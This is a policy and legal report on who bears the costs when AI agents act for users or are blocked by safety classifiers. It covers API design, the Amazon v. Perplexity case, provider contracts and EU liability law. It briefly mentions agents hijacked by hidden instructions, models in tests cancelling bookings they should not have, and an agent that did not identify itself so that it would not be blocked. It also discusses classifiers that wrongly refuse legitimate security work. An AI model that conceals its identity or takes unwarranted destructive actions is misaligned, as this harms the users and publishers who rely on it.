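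Some AI developers block their browser agents from whole categories of websites. When Anthropic began testing Claude as a Chrome extension in August 2025, it blocked the agent from sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content. An agent hijacked by hidden instructions can do a lot of damage in a bank account. But the rule blocks an insurance broker's site no matter how careful the broker is.

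ChatGPT and Claude also have directories where users can find apps and tool servers from other firms. A publisher that wants a listing must follow the provider's rules. In 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded servers that move money or carry out financial transactions for users. A payment firm could still offer such a server to builders who connected to it through the API, but it couldn't reach ordinary Claude users through the directory.

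Publishers can influence how often agents ask for confirmation by labelling their tools. Under MCP, the standard that Stripe's server uses, a publisher can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and an agent can use the label to decide whether to ask the user first. If a tool has no labels, the agent should treat it as one that may destroy data. A hotel that forgets to mark its room search as read-only may therefore lose guests because their agents ask them to confirm harmless searches.

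The hotel might also be tempted to label too few actions as destructive, since each confirmation risks losing a sale. Under the standard, software should not rely on labels from unknown servers, and in 2025 OpenAI listed incorrect labels as a common reason for rejecting apps.

*Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) recommends similar marks for ordinary APIs, because models follow written warnings such as "call this carefully" inconsistently. It is one engineer's draft, submitted to the body that maintains internet standards, and is not a standard.

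A publisher's own data can also stop a task. Anthropic's classifiers scan material from connected services, so a pharmacy's list of toxic doses or a security firm's list of software weaknesses might trigger a block. The builder receives the refusal, but the publisher's logs show only a successful request and no further ones from the agent. Gaikwad advises publishers to keep responses short and to separate their own text from text written by outsiders, mainly to save space and guard against hidden instructions. Shorter responses would probably also contain less material that could trigger a classifier.

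### A booking that stops halfway

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop needs a hotel room for a trade fair. She uses an AI travel assistant that a start-up built on a frontier model. The hotel publishes an API that accepts two requests. One holds a room for 30 minutes, and the other pays the $300 bill.

The assistant reserves the room, and the hotel replies with a reservation number and a notice about a stomach virus among the guests. The notice triggers the provider's biology classifier. The start-up's software receives a refusal, but nobody tells the hotel about it.

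For the next 30 minutes, the hotel holds a room that might go unsold. On a quiet night this costs nothing, but during the trade fair the hotel might turn away a guest who would have paid $300. The start-up can prevent this by cancelling the reservation, if the API allows it and the start-up has written the code to do so.

The start-up also has to retry, either by passing the conversation to a fallback model or by restarting the task. If the conversation includes the reservation number, the fallback model can go straight to payment. If the software restarts the task, the new model has no record of the reservation and reserves a second room.

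An idempotency key, a code that the caller sends with a request, prevents this. If the same code arrives again, the publisher returns the first result instead of repeating the operation. Gaikwad recommends that publishers support these keys for every operation with side effects and document how long a key lasts and where it has to be unique. If the hotel deletes keys after 10 minutes, a retry after 15 minutes books a second room. The start-up's software should also create the key and store it outside the conversation, because a new model might generate a different one.

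If the first request failed because of a temporary fault, the hotel shouldn't store that failure as the final result, or every retry will fail too. If the fallback model asks for a larger room under the same key, the hotel should reject the request as a conflict.

A block can do more damage if it comes after the assistant has sent the payment but before the start-up's software has recorded the result. Without an idempotency key, a retry could charge the owner another $300. She is out of pocket until somebody notices and the hotel arranges a refund, and the start-up has to deal with the complaint. Their contracts and the law determine who finally bears the loss.

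Keys don't help if the fallback model books a different hotel. Both hotels then have a valid booking, and neither knows about the other.

A preview, or dry run, reduces the risk before anything is reserved. The assistant sends a preview request, and the hotel's system returns what the real request would do without carrying it out. The owner can then approve the price and cancellation terms, and no room is held while she decides. If the preview includes the health notice, the classifier will probably block the task at that point, when there is nothing to undo. The price could still change between the preview and the reservation.

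| What goes wrong | Who bears the cost at first | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The room stays reserved but unpaid | Hotel | Short reservations, automatic cancellation |
| The reservation expires and the price rises | Owner | A quick retry |
| A retry reserves a second room | Hotel | Idempotency key for the reservation |
| A retry pays twice | Owner, until the hotel refunds her | Idempotency key for the payment |
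| The assistant needs another model to finish | Start-up | Fallback credit, where the provider offers one |

The provider bears none of these costs, although its classifier caused the interruption, and Anthropic would also bill the start-up for the biology refusal.

### When agents are not cautious enough

Agents are riskier users of an API than people in some ways. Gaikwad notes that they often retry after a timeout or an unclear result, and may change data while only exploring what an API can do. They can also send requests in bursts, and one task can produce many requests. In tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a booking they should not have. An airline might have to restore a booking after such a mistake.

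Asking users to confirm an agent's purchases can save a publisher money as well as lose it sales. Suppose 1,000 agents reach a shop's checkout in a month and 5% of users never answer the confirmation. If each of those 50 orders would have earned the shop $10, it loses $500. If a mistaken order costs the shop $25 in postage and handling, the confirmations have to prevent 20 mistaken orders, or 2% of the 1,000, to make up for the lost sales.

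Disputed payments can cost more than returns. A customer who doesn't recognise an order can ask her bank to reverse the charge, and the shop may then lose the money and the goods unless it can show that she authorised the purchase. A record of her confirmation would help, but the platform builder or the provider usually has it. Gaikwad recommends that publishers accept and log an identifier that links their records to the agent's steps, which would make it easier to find out what happened.

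There are no public figures on what publishers lose from orders dropped at a confirmation step, reservations abandoned by blocked agents, or payments disputed because an agent made them. Publishers would struggle to collect some of these figures themselves, because a blocked agent looks much like a customer who lost interest. The percentages and prices in these examples are therefore illustrative.

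### Limits and bans

A publisher can slow agents down without excluding them. Gaikwad suggests telling an agent how long to wait before retrying, and measuring its use by the size or cost of the responses instead of the number of requests. An agent that restarts after a refusal uses up its allowance faster, so a strict limit can prolong the interruption.

Other publishers try to keep agents out. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. In August 2025, Amazon changed its file to restrict crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon also earns money from agents that use Anthropic's models, because its cloud company sells access to those models.

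Security is one reason for such bans, but probably not the only one. An agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at advertisements. Perplexity, the AI company that Amazon is suing, accuses Amazon of putting advertising and upselling ahead of efficient shopping. Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature called "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites.

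### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. In a letter dated October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking steps to conceal what its agents were doing in the store.

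Amazon and Perplexity disagreed mainly about whether Perplexity's assistant should identify itself as an agent. A browser can signal that an agent is at work, but Perplexity chose not to send that signal. It had a strong reason not to, because the signal would have made it easy for Amazon to block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order, then overturned it on August 4.

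In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Smith wrote for the court that the user, not Perplexity, gained access to Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges were reluctant to extend a criminal law to cover this, partly because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The opinion contains some of the best public evidence on a publisher's losses, but that evidence is thin. The lower court had accepted that Amazon spent significantly more than $5,000, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block Comet. That figure is the minimum for a claim under the Act, so it doesn't show how much Amazon spent in total. Amazon also argued that the assistant might choose a worse price or delivery method and so put customers off. Judge Smith called the evidence for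 this weak. He was not much more impressed by the evidence of security risks, because Amazon's own expert gave only one example from a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, and Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to treat the ruling as an early guide to their legal options. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

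*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter because the judges had left open whether different facts would change the answer. The case was still undecided after the amended complaint.

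Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

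Contract law may shift the burden to customers. Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to the agents' users, not to companies such as Perplexity, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon suspended the accounts of customers who used Perplexity's assistant, but later reversed the suspensions. A shop that punishes customers for using an agent may lose them, so it has good reason to prefer a rule that binds the agent's maker.

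### A proposal for dividing the duties

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes such a rule. It asks whether people should be allowed to have an agent do what they may already do in their own account. If the publisher can always block agents, builders will invest little in agents for its site, because they could be shut out at any time. But if users can always authorize an agent, builders will invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the publisher and on other people.

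Their answer is certified delegation. An agent that meets published safety requirements gets protected access, and the publisher can still exclude any other agent. In this report's terms, they would divide the duties as follows:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Platform builder (the agent's maker) | Stay within the user's permission, collect only the data the task needs, respect rate limits, keep logs, and take responsibility for actions outside the agreed scope |
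| API publisher (the host platform) | Admit certified agents, refuse them only on evidence of a breach or risk, record the reasons, and allow appeals |
| End user (the account holder) | Give explicit permission, which she can withdraw at any time, and remain the party to the contract |

The requirements would be stricter for riskier tasks. The travel assistant in the example, if permitted only to compare hotels, would need separate authority to book and pay for one. The publisher could still suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time and with a recorded technical reason.

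If certification guaranteed access, it would resolve part of the dispute over identification. At present, an agent that identifies itself to Amazon is easier to block. With guaranteed access, the builder would have much less reason to hide the agent, and the publisher could more easily trace mistakes and limit traffic.

Publishers know their own systems best, but if they issued the certificates, they could use the requirements to keep out competitors. A government agency would be more neutral but might be too slow to keep up with the technology. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public supervision when the publisher competes with the agent's maker, as Amazon does.

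Zhang and Xu also simulated a shopping market loosely based on the Amazon dispute. The market lost 20.2% of its potential value when the publisher had full control, and 9.6% with certification. Nearly all of the gain came from greater investment in agents and very little from lower risk. They chose the numbers to illustrate their argument and did not estimate them from real markets, so the simulation does not measure Amazon's actual losses.

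The proposal covers the user, the agent's maker and the publisher, but not a separate company that supplies the model. In the interrupted booking, certification could stop the hotel from turning the travel assistant away, but the model provider's classifier could still block the assistant between reservation and payment, leaving the hotel holding the room.

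## What the contracts promise and exclude

A builder that loses money because a model refused a request or helped a criminal will look first to its contract with the provider. For most builders, that contract is a set of standard terms they accepted online. An important part is the indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims.

The terms differ in age as well as content. OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. It replaced a version from May 2025 but kept the wording of several important clauses, including those on lost profits and on leaving after a cut in service. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's terms to June 17, 2025. Google has two layers of terms for Gemini. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on March 23, but Google (2021)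 last revised the underlying general terms a year before ChatGPT appeared.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None ("as is") | It will broadly match OpenAI's documentation | None ("as is") |
| Outsiders' claims that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or to forbidden uses | Those related to its application, inputs, outputs or breaches | Those arising from misuse, breaches, or content and data used with the API |
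| Usual limit on what the provider owes | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 6 months |
| Notice of new terms | 30 days | 30 days for important changes | 30 days, but none for new functions |

### Rules that builders have to pass on

All three providers hold the builder responsible for what its end users do. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the builder is responsible for all activity under its account, and its end users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI forbids builders from letting end users break the law, violate other people's rights or bypass safety measures. Google tells builders to require their end users to comply with Google's terms.

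The five-person firm therefore needs to include the same restrictions in its own contract with the bicycle shop. If it leaves one out, it may be unable to enforce that rule against the shop, but it still has to answer to the provider.

A builder that offers several models has to satisfy several sets of rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied widely in strictness and specificity. It found complications in fields including security research.

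Providers' rules on medical use differ widely. Google bans using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to give medical advice. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but leave customers responsible for complying with the law when they use them in healthcare. Anthropic's commercial terms require the builder to decide whether a person should review the output and to warn users to check factual statements. An app that helps nurses interpret symptoms might therefore be acceptable to one provider but breach another's contract.

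Google makes the builder of an agent "solely responsible" for the actions the agent performs, and forbids the builder to bypass requests for human confirmation automatically. If the shop's owner complains about approving 200 refunds one by one, the firm cannot have its software approve them for her. OpenAI makes users of its own agent features responsible for the actions and payments those features carry out on their behalf.

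Cloud resellers add their own rules. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud has extended its use restrictions to AI agents. Customers and their end users may not use agents for high-risk activities or emergency calls, among other things.

### No promise to answer a lawful request

No provider promises in its standard terms that a model will answer every lawful request. Anthropic permits customers to use its services but does not warrant that they will be uninterrupted or error-free. Google makes no commitment about the functions, reliability or availability of its APIs, and reserves the right to filter content under its own policies.

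OpenAI comes closest to covering wrongful refusals, because it promises that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". A builder could rely on this if a documented feature didn't work. But the documentation also describes the checks that delay or withhold answers, so a wrongful refusal may still match the documentation.

Uptime guarantees are unlikely to compensate customers for refusals. If a customer has one, it usually promises a refund or credit when the service fails too often, and cloud companies typically count server errors as failures. Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, even when every substitute model has also refused. Unless the guarantee defines refusals as failures, a provider could refuse every request from a customer without lowering its reported uptime.

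### Suspensions and stricter safeguards

Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that any of the customer's users is breaking Anthropic's rules, or if serving the customer would be illegal or would materially increase Anthropic's costs. It accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost data and profits. This applies even if Anthropic is wrong, provided its belief was reasonable, so a firm in Belo's position would have little chance of compensation for 15 hours without Claude.

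OpenAI's May 2025 terms are somewhat more favorable to builders. If one end user causes a problem, OpenAI may ask the builder to suspend that user, and it steps in if the builder does not act promptly. In a security emergency, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep any suspension narrow, but it defines such an emergency to include any use that could reasonably create liability for OpenAI. Google can end access to its APIs at any time and for any reason, without liability.

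When Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, the standard terms gave customers no right to compensation for the 19 days without the model, so any refund or credit would have been voluntary. An American firm with no foreign staff might have objected that the government's order did not bar Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could have replied that it had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered. It could also have relied on a clause that excuses failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control.

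Anthropic must give 30 days' notice before it changes its terms or raises its published prices. Its commercial terms do not require notice before it makes a classifier stricter, even though a builder whose customers mostly ask for security checks could lose more from a new classifier than from a price rise.

If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI's agreement requires the company to notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave and must give 30 days' notice. The clause provides no compensation, and it is unclear whether a stricter safeguard counts as such an update. Leaving could be expensive for a customer that has committed to a minimum spend, because any unpaid part falls due at once unless the customer ends the agreement "for cause".

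### How a classifier can enforce a contract

All three providers forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. To enforce the ban, a provider would normally have to discover the breach, prove it to an arbitrator or a court, and show what it had lost. Even then, Anthropic might recover little, because its limit on damages protects both sides. A customer that paid $100,000 in the past year and used Claude to train a rival model would owe at most $100,000 for the breach. Anthropic could also ask for an order to stop the work, but the customer might already have trained the model by then.

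Anthropic's classifier for frontier model development avoids these difficulties by blocking the work before it happens. But the classifier and the contract don't cover exactly the same conduct. Suppose the five-person firm wants to train a small model that sorts the bicycle shop's emails into orders, complaints and spam. OpenAI expressly allows customers to use its output for models that classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell the models to others. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but a mail sorter for one shop hardly competes with Claude. However, the classifier may receive only a request for help with training code, which looks much the same whether the model will sort emails or compete with a frontier model.

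In arbitration, Anthropic would have to prove that the firm had breached the contract. But when the classifier blocks a request, the firm has to persuade Anthropic's support staff that it did nothing wrong. The firm pays for the refusal, and it has no claim for the lost work because Anthropic never promised to answer.

### A harmful answer and a $2 million judgment

Suppose the thief uses the coding agent to steal card numbers from an outside company's checkout. That company sues and wins $2 million. The five-person firm bought the model from its provider, not a reseller, and has paid the provider $100,000 over the past year.

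If the company sues the firm, the firm can't rely on its provider to indemnify it. Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify customers only against intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, and Google's terms for the Gemini API include no indemnity for customers. The firm could sue its provider for breach of contract, but it would need to identify a promise the provider broke, which is difficult when the provider sold the model "as is".

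Even if the firm found one, Anthropic or OpenAI would normally owe no more than $100,000. Google would owe about $50,000 if the firm had spent the same amount each month, and it can choose to supply the API again instead of paying. All three contracts exclude indirect losses, and the provider would probably argue that a debt to an outsider is one. If that argument succeeded, the firm would recover nothing.

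OpenAI's liability limits have one exception, which applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in an ordinary mistake, or if it did wrong on purpose. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) records the same exception in the current version. To use this exception, the firm would have to show something much worse than a classifier that failed to recognise one thief.

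The company may prefer to sue the provider, which has more money. The limits on damages do not bind the company, because it never agreed to them. But if the company wins, the provider can seek reimbursement from the firm.

| Provider | Most the firm could normally recover if the company sues the firm | What the firm may have to cover if the company sues the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100,000 | $2 million and the cost of the defence |
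| OpenAI | $100,000 | $2 million and legal costs |
| Google | $50,000 | $2 million and legal costs |

The customer's duty to indemnify the provider has no upper limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts cap damages for both sides, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. The provider must therefore cover copyright and similar claims without limit, and the customer must do the same for claims over misuse. Google's contract caps only Google's liability.

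The firm's best defence would be in Anthropic's contract, under which Anthropic gives up its indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement. If the company won because Anthropic had broken the law, the firm could refuse to pay that part. It is less clear whether the firm could refuse if Anthropic had only been careless, since negligence isn't on the list. OpenAI's May 2025 clause has no exception for OpenAI's own fault, and it covers any claim related to the builder's application, even if the builder followed every rule.

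In practice, the firm could not pay. With 300 customers at $50 a month, it takes in $180,000 a year, so the judgment equals about 11 years of revenue. If the company had sued only the firm, it would bear most of the $2 million loss itself. If it had sued the provider, the provider would have to pay and would be left with a claim against a bankrupt firm. A provider can recover its losses from a small builder only up to the limit of the builder's assets and insurance coverage.

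### Limits of the intellectual property indemnity

The claims that providers do cover have little to do with safety, and the protection is narrower for builders of agents than it may seem. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with technology from other companies. An agent is such a combination, because it joins Claude to the shop's code, Stripe's server and the firm's own software. The exclusion applies only if the claim arises from the combination, but the parties could dispute whether it does.

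OpenAI's promise to cover claims about its models' output does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant safety features. A builder that loosens a filter to reduce wrongful refusals could therefore lose cover against a copyright claim if the filter was relevant to that claim.

Buying a model through a reseller can change who provides the indemnity. Google Cloud promises to cover intellectual property claims about both its training data and its models' output. But the list of covered services that Google Cloud (2026) published in April, which has since been replaced, included only Google's own foundation models. A builder that bought Claude through Google Cloud under that list could not assume that Google's promise applied, and would have had to check whether Anthropic's did.

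### A wrongful refusal that ruins a $50,000 job

Suppose a large online shop hires the firm to find and repair weaknesses in its checkout before a holiday sale, for $50,000. The work is legal and the shop has authorised it. On the last night, the provider's classifier blocks the agent, and the fallback model cannot finish in time. The shop cancels the job and pays nothing.

The firm has again paid its provider $100,000 in the past year, so the loss is smaller than the cap at Anthropic and OpenAI and about equal to the cap at Google. The cap is not what stops the firm from recovering its money. It has two other problems:

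- The provider did not promise to answer the request, so there is probably no breach.
- All three contracts exclude lost profits, and those of Anthropic and Google also exclude lost revenue.

The firm would therefore normally recover nothing from any of the three. Anthropic might give it the small credit for moving the conversation to another model, but the firm could not reclaim anything it paid a competing provider to finish the job, because Anthropic excludes the cost of substitute services. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence could in theory let the firm recover the full $50,000, but a single false positive would hardly qualify.

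If a thief gets in through a security hole that nobody fixed, the shop may lose more than the firm. The shop has no contract with the provider, and OpenAI and Google both state that outsiders gain no rights under their terms, so it can claim only against the firm. The result depends on what the firm promised. If the firm guaranteed to finish by a fixed date, it may owe damages on top of its lost fee. If it copied the provider's exclusions into its own contract, the shop bears the loss. The firm is safer promising no more than its provider promises it, though a large customer may refuse those terms.

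### The case for and against these terms

The providers' case for excluding liability is that they know little about each use. A request may cost a few cents, and the price is the same for a bicycle shop as for a hospital. The provider cannot see what a mistake would cost or whether anyone will check the answer. The builder knows more about its customers and decides what its agent may do, so it can reduce the risk with log-ins, spending limits and human review. If the provider paid for every loss, builders would have less reason to take these precautions.

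A provider could instead charge every builder slightly more and cover the losses itself. If 10,000 builders each paid $100,000 a year and one of them caused $2 million of harm, spreading the loss evenly would add $200, or 0.2%, to each bill. But nobody knows whether one in 10,000 is the right rate, and a new jailbreak could affect many builders at once. A flat charge would also make careful builders subsidise careless ones.

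Companies outside AI commonly limit their liability too. ConductAtlas found clauses of this general type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, which include shops and health services.

The objection to these terms is that they leave builders with risks they can neither negotiate nor inspect. The five-person firm cannot test the classifier before it changes, see its threshold or find out how often it wrongly blocks security work. Anthropic nevertheless has customers agree that neither side counts as the contract's drafter. This is meant to stop courts from reading unclear clauses against Anthropic, as they often do with the party that wrote a contract.

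Small losses are also hardly worth pursuing. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration and bar class actions. If a stricter classifier cost 1,000 builders $500 each, they would lose $500,000 in total, but each would have to bring its own claim. OpenAI allows small claims in court and groups similar arbitration cases when the same lawyers file many of them, which may reduce the cost. The exclusions on lost profits would still apply.

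The argument about unknown uses is a good reason to limit the provider's liability for harm that depends on how a builder uses the model. It is a weaker reason to ask a five-person firm for an unlimited indemnity that the firm could never pay. It is an even weaker reason to limit liability for wrongful refusals, because the provider controls the classifier and records which requests are blocked. The provider could promise notice before tightening a safeguard, or a fast review of disputed blocks, without knowing what each job is worth.

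Large buyers can get better terms. In the version of its agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it. OpenAI can no longer suspend a federal customer simply for breaking the agreement, and it must refund unused fees if it discontinues a service. Its liability for injury or death caused by its negligence has no cap. Some of these changes reflect legal limits rather than bargaining power, since US law generally bars federal agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses. OpenAI still doesn't promise the government that its models will answer lawful requests, and it still excludes liability for lost profits in most cases.

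## How law and insurance divide the risk

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The law of the place where a cardholder or patient sues determines what they can claim and from whom, and insurance often determines whether they are paid.

### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. American negligence law has a similar test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

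The principle works well when one party controls the danger, but with an AI agent, the provider, the platform builder and the end user can each prevent part of the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from producing prohibited content, are more reliable when built into the model than when every builder has to add its own. But a provider can't foresee all the risks that appear only once a builder has given the model particular tools.

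Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief uses the five-person firm's coding agent to steal $2 million, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The provider could halve the risk with a better classifier, and the firm's share of the cost would be $1,000. The firm could also halve the risk itself with identity checks that cost $2,000.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total |
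|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Provider only | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Firm only | $2,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Both | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |

The provider can prevent thefts at the lowest cost, but if it alone pays for them, the firm has no reason to check identities and the total stays at $11,000. The provider could require the checks by contract, but it would then have to make sure the firm did them. A negligence rule could in theory get both to act, because each would pay if it had skipped a worthwhile precaution. But a court would need to know what a better classifier would have cost and how many thefts it would have stopped, and the provider has most of that information.

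The example also assumes that the firm can pay. If it has only $100,000, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1,000 a year instead of $20,000. Halving the risk would save it $500, which is less than the checks cost. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof", a term that Steven Shavell examined in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The law can make a richer company liable as well, or require the firm to carry insurance.

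### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, takes the first approach. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

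Software now counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells a product under its own name also counts as a manufacturer, so the five-person firm is the manufacturer of its agent even though it didn't train the model. The model is probably a component, which would make its provider a component manufacturer.

However, the Directive would do little for the victims in the coding example. Only natural persons can claim, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work; and the loss of data that isn't used for work. A bicycle shop's corrupted order records don't qualify. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises, so people whose card numbers are stolen would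 have to rely on other laws.

A health app fits the rules better. Suppose a start-up sells a health assistant that runs on a frontier model. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user suffers an injury valued at $500,000.

| Party | When the user can claim from it | How it might avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The app was defective, even if the fault came from the model | Prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time |
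| Model provider | The model was defective and made the app defective | Use the same defence, or prove that the start-up's design caused the defect |
| Importer | The manufacturer of the app or the model is outside the EU | Use the same knowledge defence |
| Distributor | The user can't identify a liable company in the EU | Name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

If both the start-up and the provider are liable, the user can claim the full $500,000 from either. If the start-up has only $100,000, the provider has to cover the rest. But if the model worked properly and the start-up's design was at fault, the user may recover only $100,000. EU countries may set up compensation funds for such cases, but they don't have to.

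#### Where the contracts still matter

No contract can limit the injured user's rights under the Directive. An "as is" clause in the provider's contract with the start-up therefore doesn't bind the user. It may still bind the start-up, because the Directive leaves claims between the liable companies largely to national law. A provider that pays the user could therefore try to recover the money from the start-up under an indemnity in their contract.

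The Directive makes one exception to protect small software firms. A small firm that supplies a component can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't recover its losses from the firm. This helps a small supplier that sells to a large carmaker, for example. But with AI agents, the component usually comes from a company worth many billions, and the manufacturer of the finished product may have five employees.

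#### Updates, jailbreaks and evidence

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Providers usually keep this control because they run their models on their own servers or those of a reseller. A provider that learns of a dangerous jailbreak and doesn't fix it may therefore be liable for resulting injuries. If the model was defective, a criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the provider's liability.

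The Directive also gives providers some protection. A model isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so the improved classifier in Fable 5.2 doesn't by itself prove that Fable 5.1 was unsafe.

Claimants would normally struggle to prove anything about a classifier they cannot inspect. But if a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results or records of blocked requests. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

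#### Uneven national laws

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that three countries had finished, twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

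In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts should interpret their existing laws to match it where they can, but victims still have less certainty. Products that reached the market before December 9 also stay under the old rules, which did not explicitly mention software. An agent that went on sale in November may therefore fall under different rules from an almost identical one that goes on sale in January.

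National laws may also differ after the deadline. Reed Smith reports that Finland will hold companies liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany generally won't. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could help claimants benefit from the presumptions more easily, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### What the AI Act adds

Unlike the Directive, which compensates people after harm, the EU's AI Act sets duties for companies in advance. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which names four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. If a risk is unacceptable, the code requires them to restrict the model or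 not release it.

Most duties on companies that build AI systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent for bicycle shops would normally fall outside these categories. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

The package also changed the rules for a company that adapts someone else's AI system to a high-risk use. If the five-person firm bought a general-purpose agent and turned it into an exam-grading tool, the firm would become the system's provider under the Act. The original provider would have to supply technical documents, explain known weaknesses and allow access for testing. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt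 the system in this way. The firm would then be legally responsible for the system without receiving this help.

A breach of the AI Act can also support a claim for compensation. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. The delay to the high-risk duties therefore also delays some of the help this presumption could give victims.

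The Act will require high-risk systems to perform consistently and cope with faults, and it mentions backup plans as one way to do this. If an exam grader stops whenever a classifier blocks an essay about poison, its builder might need a fallback model to comply. The Act could therefore make builders responsible for limiting the damage from refusals they don't control.

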